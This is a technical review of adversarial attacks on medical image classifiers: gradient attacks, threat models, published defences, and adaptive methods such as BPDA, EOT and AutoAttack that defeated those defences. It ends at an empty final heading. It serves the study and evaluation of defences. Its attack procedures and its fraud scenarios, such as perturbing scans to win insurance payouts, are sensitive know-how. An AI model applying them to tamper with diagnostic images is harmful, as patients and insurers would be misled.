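# Adaptive attacks on adversarial defences in medical image analysis

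## Adversarial examples and the defences built for medical images

Neural networks can grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, separate malignant moles from benign ones and outline tumours on MRI scans. Like other image-reading networks, they can give a wrong answer, often with near-total confidence, when someone deliberately changes the pixels so slightly that a doctor comparing the two images sees no difference. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

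Researchers have responded with a range of defences for medical networks. Many did well in their designers' own experiments, but those experiments made flawed assumptions about the attacker. Understanding the flaw requires knowing how an ordinary attack works.

### How an attacker computes the change

A network has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. For an image x with correct label y, a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the output is, and it is lower when the network gives y a higher probability. Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient, written ∇ₓL, has one value per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter.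 The attacker then changes the pixels to raise the loss.

Some limit has to keep the change invisible. The usual one is a perturbation budget ε: no single pixel may move by more than ε (mathematicians call this a bound on the L∞ norm). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used up the whole budget in one step, and called the result the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

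$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no attack within the budget could do better.

Suppose four pixels have brightness 120, 64, 200 and 31 on a scale of 256 grey levels, and a budget of 1/256 lets the attack change each by one level. If the gradient at these pixels is +0.8, −0.3, +0.05 and −1.2, measured as change in loss per full range of brightness, FGSM changes them to 121, 63, 201 and 30. This raises the loss by roughly (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 1.2)/256, or 0.009, which is negligible. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. If the gradient had an average size of only 0.01, changing every value by one level would raise the loss by about 5.9. For the standard cross-entropy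 loss, that reduces the probability of the correct diagnosis from 99% to about 0.3%.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in general by the way these small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who changes each input by ε can shift the output by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the change per pixel stays fixed.

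Real networks are not linear, so a gradient computed at the original image becomes unreliable as the pixels move. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps of size α, recomputed the gradient each time, and clipped every pixel that had strayed out of the budget. This is the basic iterative method, BIM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\}$$

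Projected gradient descent, PGD, is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it with a general projection Π, which returns the image to the nearest point of the permitted set S:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)))$$

With a per-pixel budget, projecting and clipping are the same operation. PGD's distinguishing feature in practice is that it starts from a random image within the budget, so the attacker can run it again from a different starting image when it fails.

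This example perturbs the same four pixels in three steps of 0.4 grey levels. The gradient at the third pixel changes sign after the first step.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 64 | 200 | 31 |
| After step 1 | 120.4 | 63.6 | 200.4 | 30.6 |
| After step 2 | 120.8 | 63.2 | 200.0 | 30.2 |
| Step 3 before clipping | 121.2 | 62.8 | 199.6 | 29.8 |
| Step 3 after clipping | 121 | 63 | 199.6 | 30 |
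| FGSM, for comparison | 121 | 63 | 201 | 30 |

The third pixel ends up darker than it began, whereas FGSM had made it brighter. Over thousands of pixels, such corrections matter a lot. Attacks on medical images often use much finer steps than these. For example, Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, used a budget of 1/256 and a step of 0.02/256, and their rule for the number of steps gives 100.

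PGD became the standard test partly because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But the conjecture applies only to attackers who can get a useful gradient, and several defences work by making the gradient uninformative.

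All the formulas so far push the image away from the correct label and accept any wrong answer. That is an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the answer, a label c, and steps downhill on the loss for that label, so the plus sign becomes a minus:

$$x_{adv} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, c))$$

The two kinds of attack are equivalent in a test with two outcomes, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, but not in one with five grades of eye disease. Medical studies also often use a variant called the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, which replaces the loss with the gap between the network's raw score for the correct class and its highest raw score for any other class. The attack shrinks this gap until the other class scores higher.

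### Threat models

An attack result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker could do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Goals include whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. Capabilities are usually expressed as a perturbation budget, which is a crude measure because a real fraudster has no reason to respect a limit of one grey level. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend the convention because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Resistance to small changes does not, however, show that a model will hold up under those conditions.

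Medical studies differ most in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the defence and the model with all its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs. An attacker who cannot submit images may train a substitute model, create adversarial images that fool it, and use them on the real target. This transfer attack works surprisingly often, because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Yao and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, in which the attacker knew the network's architecture but not its parameters.

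Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography, justifies white-box tests. It requires a system to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply it strictly. They accept fresh random numbers drawn for each image as a secret, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because anyone could work it out by subtraction. The principle is also fairly realistic in medicine, because the diagnostic network is usually part of a commercial product. As Levy, Amit and colleagues point out in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022), an attacker can buy the product and extract the model.

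### The first attacks on medical classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, applied these methods to medical images. They built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems: one for diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three started from the same off-the-shelf network, ResNet-50. The PGD attack ran for 20 steps with a budget of 0.02, about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The team also tried adversarial patches, which are visible stickers that the attacker computes once and can put on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches cut from ordinary images that the network classified most strongly. The accuracies were as follows.

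| Input images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

Finlayson and colleagues called the transfer attacks "black box", although the attacker's substitute model had the same architecture as the target. This favoured the attacker, but less than it might seem, because most medical classifiers of the time were fine-tuned versions of a handful of public networks.

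In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) later found that medical image networks could be fooled with smaller perturbations than networks that classify everyday photographs. They attributed this partly to the complex textures of biological tissue, but mostly to the use of very large networks, designed to sort photographs into many categories, for much simpler diagnostic tasks.

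Finlayson and colleagues suggest that people might attack medical classifiers for money. American doctors often earn a fee for each procedure, and a court had recently sentenced a Florida dermatologist to 22 years in prison after more than three thousand unnecessary ones. An insurer might respond by paying for surgery only when a classifier confirms the diagnosis from the image. A dishonest doctor could then perturb images so that the classifier confirms the diagnosis, preferably choosing borderline images on which human experts disagree. Substituting an image of another patient's melanoma would be simpler, but retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could check for that. A perturbed image would still match the patient. Insurers could also perturb mildly positive retinal images to reduce the number of operations they have to cover,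 and a drug company could perturb images in a trial to increase the measured shrinkage of tumours.

In a shorter *Science* article for a policy audience, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) tied the argument to upcoding, the widespread practice of billing for a more expensive service than the one performed. They acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The experiments establish that the attack works on realistic classifiers, but the motives are extrapolated, reasonably, from existing fraud. Levy and colleagues later added less commercial motives, including ransom, sabotage, and a patient's wish to move up the queue for treatment. Each of these schemes also requires access to the image file before it is classified, which depends on hospital network security.

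### Families of defence

**Adversarial training** changes what the network learns from. At each step of training the defender attacks the current version of the network and trains it on the resulting images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ that most increases the model's loss, and the outer minimisation trains the model to reduce that loss. Li, Pan and Zhu trained classifiers of chest X-rays and retinal scans on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and added a detector for attacks. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean images. This is an ethical problem as well as a technical one, because all patients are exposed to the lower accuracy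 while only those whose images someone attacks benefit from the defence.

**Denoising, or purification,** tries to remove the perturbation. Xue and colleagues placed an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, inside a medical classifier and trained the combined network to give the same diagnosis for clean and noisy versions of an image. More recent designs use diffusion models to remove the perturbation. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a risk specific to medicine: the part of a scan that decides the diagnosis may cover only a few pixels, and denoising can erase it along with the perturbation.

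Other defences change the network's architecture. If small changes add up because networks behave almost linearly, a less linear network should resist them better. Taghanaki and colleagues inserted layers of radial basis functions after each block of a standard network. The output of these functions depends on the distance between the incoming signal and a learned centre.

An **ensemble** averages the predictions of several networks, in the hope that a perturbation computed for one will not fool the rest. Paul and colleagues used an ensemble for lung nodules on CT slices and included adversarial images in the training set.

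**Detectors** leave the classifier unchanged and try to reject adversarial images. Li and Zhu recorded the activity in the last hidden layer of a chest X-ray classifier for many clean images, fitted a Gaussian distribution to it, and flagged any image whose activity fell far outside it. For some years, detection looked like the most promising defence. Ma and colleagues reported that simple detectors achieved an AUC above 98% against every attack they tried on three medical datasets.

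### Measuring success

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a classifier gets 180 of 200 X-rays right, and an attacker can make it misclassify 150 of those, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 15%. Some researchers first discard the images that the model misclassifies without an attack, which raises both figures, so results from different papers are not always comparable. When a detector guards the classifier, an attack should count as successful only if it changes the diagnosis and gets past the detector.

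Segmentation networks produce an outline instead of a label. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If a tumour covers 100 pixels and the network marks 80, of which 60 are correct, the score is 120/180, or 0.67. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Detectors are harder to judge. A detector gives each image a suspicion score, and its AUC is the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a detector below that tends to rate adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. The AUC averages over every possible alarm threshold, but a hospital has to choose one. TPR@90 is closer to practice because it measures the share of adversarial images that the detector catches when the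 threshold lets it reject 10% of clean ones. That 10% is still a lot of false alarms, since a department that takes 500 clean scans a day would get 50 of them.

A detector's AUC can be much higher than the share of attacks it catches at a given threshold. Suppose ten clean images have suspicion scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Of ten adversarial images, one scores 95, one scores 85 and eight score 75. The first outranks nine clean images, the second eight, and each of the others seven. That makes 9 + 8 + 56 = 73 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUC is 73%. With the threshold just above 90, the detector rejects one clean image in ten. It also catches only one of the ten adversarial images, the one scoring 95, which is no better than rejecting a tenth of all images at random.

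An AUC in the seventies is a very poor guide to how many attacks a hospital would stop. Yao and colleagues tested a detector that measures how densely clean images cluster around a new one. On chest X-rays that they had perturbed to evade detection, its AUC was 73.1% but its TPR@90 was only 6.8%. On retinal images, against another version of the attack, the same detector had an AUC of 73.4% and a TPR@90 of 13.2%, while a different detector with an AUC of 73.2% had a TPR@90 of 35.5%.

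### Static and adaptive attackers

Each of these figures depends on the attack used to measure it. Robustness is defined by the worst-case image within the perturbation budget, and nobody can search all the possible images, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. High robust accuracy can mean that few adversarial examples exist or that the attacker used the wrong method to search for them.

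A static attacker uses a standard method and ignores the defence. Against Li and Zhu's detector, this means running PGD on the classifier alone. Nothing in that attack keeps the hidden-layer activity normal, so the activity moves far from anything a clean image produces, and the detector flags the image. An adaptive attacker designs the attack after the defence is fixed, knowing how it works. The simplest change is to add the detector's score to the loss, so that each step changes the pixels both to alter the diagnosis and to make detection less likely. Against a denoiser, the adaptive attacker computes the gradient through the denoiser and the classifier as one system. Established methods also exist for defences that contain a step with no useful gradient (BPDA) or make random choices (EOT). AutoAttack, a strong standard set of four attacks, is also static unless someone adapts it to the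 defence.

Carlini and colleagues call a test against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", because a defence has to pass it but passing proves little. Carlini had reason to be blunt, since other researchers had cited an earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner to justify testing nothing harder. That paper had tested detectors against an attacker who was unaware of them, but only to show that some failed even then. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of networks that predict how their surroundings will change, applies the same standard. It classes any study with a fixed perturbation and a fixed defence as non-adaptive, and does not accept it as evidence that the defence withstands an attacker who knows about it. Levy and colleagues reviewed the published defences for medical imaging and found none whose designers had considered such an attacker.

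## How an adaptive attack on a defence is designed and checked

Researchers in general computer vision developed the procedure for attacking a known defence mostly between 2017 and 2020, as they broke a series of published defences. They used handwritten digits and everyday photographs, but the procedure depends on the classifier and its defence, not on what the images show, so it also applies to X-rays and tissue slides.

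### One loss for classifier and detector

An attacker facing a detector wants both a wrong diagnosis and a low suspicion score, but a gradient attack minimises a single loss. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, combined the two aims into one loss. They examined ten detection methods from seven papers and considered three attackers: one who does not know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its training method but not its parameters.

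Where the detector was a separate network, they built a combined classifier G. Let the classifier give raw scores Z_F(x)_i for N classes, and let the detector give a score Z_D(x) that is positive for suspicious images. Then

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

G has one extra class, "adversarial". Suppose an X-ray scores 6 for pneumonia and 2 for healthy. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × 6 = 9, so G labels the image "adversarial". If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra class scores only 0.5 × 6 = 3, so G labels it "pneumonia". A pneumonia X-ray that G labels "healthy" has fooled both the classifier and the detector, so the attacker can run the standard CW attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier.

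Carlini and Wagner ran an adaptive attack on a detector by Gong, Wang and Ku that had recognised adversarial digits with 98% accuracy. The attack succeeded every time. The average size of the change to the image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

The same method failed against another detector, which runs the classifier many times with random neurons switched off and flags any image on which the predictions vary. It still caught 60% of the attacks, and would have seemed a fairly strong defence if Carlini and Wagner had stopped there. They traced the failure to their own loss. They had computed the variation from probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no fixed weighting of the terms worked. They removed the detector from the loss and instead attacked the average of many copies of the network,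 each with random neurons switched off. When all the copies give the same wrong answer, the predictions no longer vary. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On small colour photographs it needed changes about five times larger than before, but they were still invisible.

### From reading the code to the final number

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, made this kind of trial and error into a procedure.

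The attacker starts by reading the paper and the code to find the component that the defence relies on. Complicated defences often rely on only one. For example, a classifier by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma combined three networks and four scoring terms, and standard attacks had little effect on it. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only one differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone cut accuracy to below 5%.

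The next step is to choose the loss, which should cover everything between the input image and the final decision, including any step that cleans the image first. Each additional term is a risk because the terms compete for the same small perturbation budget and the attacker has to choose their weights. Tramèr and colleagues keep the attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent, partly because a simple attack is easier to debug.

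The loss also has to be consistent, meaning that a higher value always brings the attacker closer to success. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied had a separate detector for each class and predicted the class whose detector scored highest. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the wrong ones score 3 and 1, this attack can raise all three scores, to 9, 7 and 5. The loss rises from 3 to 7, but the prediction doesn't change. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and pushed its score above all the others. With the alarm threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%.

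A particularly useful loss measures how far the network's internal activity on the attacked image differs from its activity on a clean image of another class. The attacker changes the attacked image until the two match. Any statistic that a detector computes from this activity will then look normal, so the loss does not need to include the detector's formula.

The attacker then has to run the attack to convergence by adding steps until accuracy stops falling, trying other step sizes and random starting points, and finally trying a different kind of attack. If the results suggest a better loss, the attacker repeats the process with it.

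The last step is to combine the results image by image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend running many attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. Suppose a classifier gets all 100 test scans right, attack A fools it on scans 1 to 60, and attack B fools it on scans 41 to 90. Reporting only attack A, the stronger of the two, gives a robust accuracy of 40%. But only ten scans survive both attacks, so the correct figure is 10%.

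This rule has to be applied carefully when the defence makes random choices, because enough attempts will produce a wrong answer by luck. The classifier by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma misclassified even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. A fair test has to measure how often a randomised defence misclassifies each altered image.

### When the gradient is useless

All of this assumes that the gradient leads towards adversarial images. With gradient masking, it no longer does, even though those images still exist. Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design makes it inevitable, and they distinguish three forms.

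- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or because the computation is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** arise when the defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, so that the gradient becomes enormous or shrinks to nothing.

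They looked at nine defences that the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference had accepted and whose authors claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

### BPDA, with JPEG compression as an example

JPEG compression is a simple purification defence. It cuts the image into 8×8-pixel blocks, turns each block into 64 coefficients that describe coarse and fine patterns, divides every coefficient by a fixed number and rounds the result. The rounding discards fine detail, and the designer hopes that it also removes the perturbation.

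If a coefficient is 37 and its divisor is 10, JPEG rounds 3.7 to 4, and decompression turns that into 40. Coefficients of 36.9 and 37.1 also come out as 40, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is exactly zero, even if a lower value would help the attacker. The same is true for almost all coefficient values, so PGD stays where it started.

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, gets round this by treating the two halves of the gradient computation differently. In the forward pass the attacker runs the image through the real JPEG step and the classifier. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces JPEG with a function that has a usable slope. Compression leaves an image looking nearly the same, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If g is the compression step and f the classifier, the approximation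 at an image x̂ is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker compresses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed version and uses it to update the uncompressed one. In the example, the gradient at the compressed value, 40, points downward, so the attacker lowers the coefficient from 37 to 36, 35 and then 34. The first two steps leave the classifier's input at 40. At 34, JPEG rounds 3.4 to 3 and the classifier receives 30. The compression has magnified the perturbation here, because changing the coefficient by 3 changed the classifier's input by 10.

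Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real JPEG step in the forward pass and uses a differentiable stand-in only in the backward pass. An attacker who left JPEG out of both passes would be attacking an undefended classifier, and JPEG's rounding might then erase the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both passes made some attacks far weaker and others completely ineffective. BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

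JPEG compression was one of five image transformations that Guo, Rana and colleagues had tested as defences. The strongest of the five kept accuracy above 60% in their experiments. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0% under the same limit on perturbation size, using targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones.

The stand-in can be a function other than the identity. For example, "thermometer encoding" replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer, and Athalye and colleagues approximated its abrupt jumps with smooth ramps. But the stand-in has to resemble the real step, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against using BPDA as a general method for any function without a gradient.

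### EOT, for defences that make random choices

If a defence resizes or shifts each image at random, the gradient from one run fits only that run. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over many draws r₁ to rₙ of the defence's random choices:

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{\nabla_x f(x, r_1) + \nabla_x f(x, r_2) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x, r_n)}{n}$$

Here f(x, r) is the defended model's output on input x when its random choices are r. With enough draws of r, the average of the gradients approaches the gradient of the model's average output, and the attacker follows this average as in any other gradient-based attack.

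Suppose the gradient at one pixel is +3 in half of the draws and −1 in the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. A single draw gives the wrong direction half the time, while the average of ten draws is wrong about 5% of the time.

Xie and colleagues defended a photograph classifier by randomly resizing and padding each image. They tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns, which reduced its accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on a wider range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) and reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

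Attacks on some defences need both backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and averaging over randomness. ME-Net deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image with a method that has no convenient gradient. Its designers used BPDA but did not average over the random deletions at each step, and their attack reduced accuracy to about 35%. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 15%.

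Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable to deal with vanishing gradients. Some purifiers replace an image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Instead of computing a gradient through that long search, the attacker can look for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged. Purifiers are imperfect in practice, though. One called Defense-GAN slightly alters even its own generator's images, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against it instead and succeeded only 45% of the time.

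These are some of their results from 2018. The rows use different datasets and budgets, so only the drop within each row is meaningful.

| Defence | Form of masking | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations (strongest) | Shattered and stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
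| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (purification by a generative network) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training alone, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy at the same budget as the second row, so adding thermometer encoding lowered robustness. This is probably because the designers had trained the network on adversarial images from their own weak attack. Of the nine defences, the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for either.

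### What the designers' own adaptive tests missed

By 2020 most designers knew that they had to attack their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and wrote that almost all had undergone an adaptive test, although their own notes describe three as lacking one. They still lowered the accuracy of every defence they attacked, or evaded its detector, using only well-known techniques.

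Pang, Xu and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks with a reward for differing in their predictions for the wrong classes, so that one perturbation would be less likely to fool them all. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they reported 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. They used many attacks, but ran BIM, PGD and a closely related attack for only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Those steps add up to exactly the budget, so if PGD's random start puts a pixel at the wrong edge of its permitted range, they can only bring it back to its original value. This may be why BIM, which starts from the original image, beat PGD in the reported results. Tramèr and colleagues found that result suspicious and gradually strengthened the attack.

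| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| Second attack, working inward from a badly distorted image | 5% |
| Second attack repeated | 0% |

None of the steps in this table required any insight into the defence. More than half of the reported robustness disappeared when the attack used a larger step size and 50 steps, and the rest of the drop came from running the attack for longer.

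A detector called "The Odds Are Odd", by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, failed for a different reason. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much this shrinks the gap between the predicted class's score and another class's. If noise reduces a clean image's gap from 8 to 7, for example, the shift is 1 and the image passes. PGD keeps increasing the network's confidence, so its image might have a gap of 30 that noise cuts to 12. The detector flags this shift of 18. The CW attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the gap is perhaps 0.1, and noise pushes the image back to its original class, with a gap of −6. The detector also flags this shift of 6.1.

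Because their defence was random, the designers attacked it with PGD combined with EOT. This made the adversarial images more resistant to noise, but the loss they used left the images' abnormal confidence in place, so the detector still caught many of them. The designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues saw that the adversarial images needed both ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise, so they used PGD to match all the raw scores of a clean image from another class. That alone reduced detection to 17%, and applying EOT to the new loss reduced it to 0%, below the rate of false alarms on clean images.

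Some of the thirteen defences kept part of their accuracy. One, which blends each image with random others, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, roughly the accuracy of the same network without the blending. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed the results.

### AutoAttack and its limits

A standard test with no settings to choose would prevent mistakes like the ten-step attack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced one, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

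**APGD-CE** is PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget to explore. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled.

**APGD-DLR** uses the same procedure with another loss. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A designer can cause this by accident just by multiplying all raw scores by a large constant, which changes no decision. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, removes the effect by dividing one gap between scores by another:

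$$\text{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the highest raw score of any wrong class minus the raw score of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 9 and the other two score 6 and 3, the ratio is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change it.

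**FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. It needs no gradient, so gradient masking cannot stop it.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models. For all but one, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Using a variety of attacks was important, since one model had 89.48% accuracy against APGD-CE but 0% against APGD-DLR. Taghanaki and colleagues, who also proposed the radial basis function layers for medical networks, had reported 64.25% robust accuracy for their model on handwritten digits, but AutoAttack reduced it to 0%.

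The DLR loss needs at least three class scores, and the targeted version in AutoAttack needs at least four. A classifier that only separates pneumonia from no pneumonia has two, so AutoAttack's standard set of attacks cannot run on it without changes. The score difference used in the CW loss is a natural replacement for the DLR loss.

AutoAttack does not work directly on a detector, because it has no term for the suspicion score. Random defences need a modified version. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step, left out FAB and scored each Square Attack change by its average effect. In all nine tests of randomised models, this version produced lower accuracy than the designers had reported. Attacks on purifiers with a non-differentiable step also need BPDA. Diffusion purifiers are both random and very deep. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites work in which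 their apparent robustness collapsed once the attackers computed the gradient correctly and sampled enough random draws.

Even where AutoAttack runs, it can miss adversarial examples that an adaptive attack finds. "k-Winners Take All" keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the others to zero, which deliberately destroys the gradient. AutoAttack cut its accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around each image and reduced accuracy to 0.16% in a similar test. AutoAttack did not fully break two of the four defences studied by both Tramèr's team and AutoAttack's developers, Croce and Hein, who call it a minimal test.

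### Signs of a bad evaluation

A reader can often spot gradient masking from the published numbers. Athalye and colleagues list results that should be impossible if the attack is working.

Accuracy should fall to chance or below when the perturbation budget is huge. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget for a ten-class ensemble, and argued that the falling curve was evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, and found a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code that made the gradient numerically unstable. After they removed it and made a few routine improvements to the attack, accuracy at a normal budget fell from 57% to under 5%.

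A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but 67% against adversarial images made on a different model. The black-box Square Attack reduced the accuracy of k-Winners Take All to 20.4%, while the gradient-based APGD-CE reduced it to 40.0%.

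A single-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and random noise should not find adversarial images where a gradient-based attack finds none. A larger perturbation budget should always help the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues add that an adaptive attack should do clearly better than one that ignores the defence. If the two give nearly the same result, the adaptive attack is probably poor.

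For detectors, Carlini and Wagner also ask designers to report the share of attacks caught when the detector wrongly flags only 1% of clean images, which is far stricter than TPR@90. They also ask for tests on more than one dataset. One detector they studied seemed to work on handwritten digits because the images have black borders and the attacks had put faint marks on them, but it was useless on photographs. A similar artefact could easily occur in X-rays, many of which also have black margins.

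Passing all these checks is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. The published results for The Odds Are Odd showed no obvious warning sign, but its detection rate still fell to zero under an adaptive attack. The path an attack takes also cannot replace its result as evidence of robustness. In a small experiment on pictures of clothing, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) found that adversarially trained networks with similar loss curves and gradient directions differed substantially in robust accuracy.

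### Can a machine do it?

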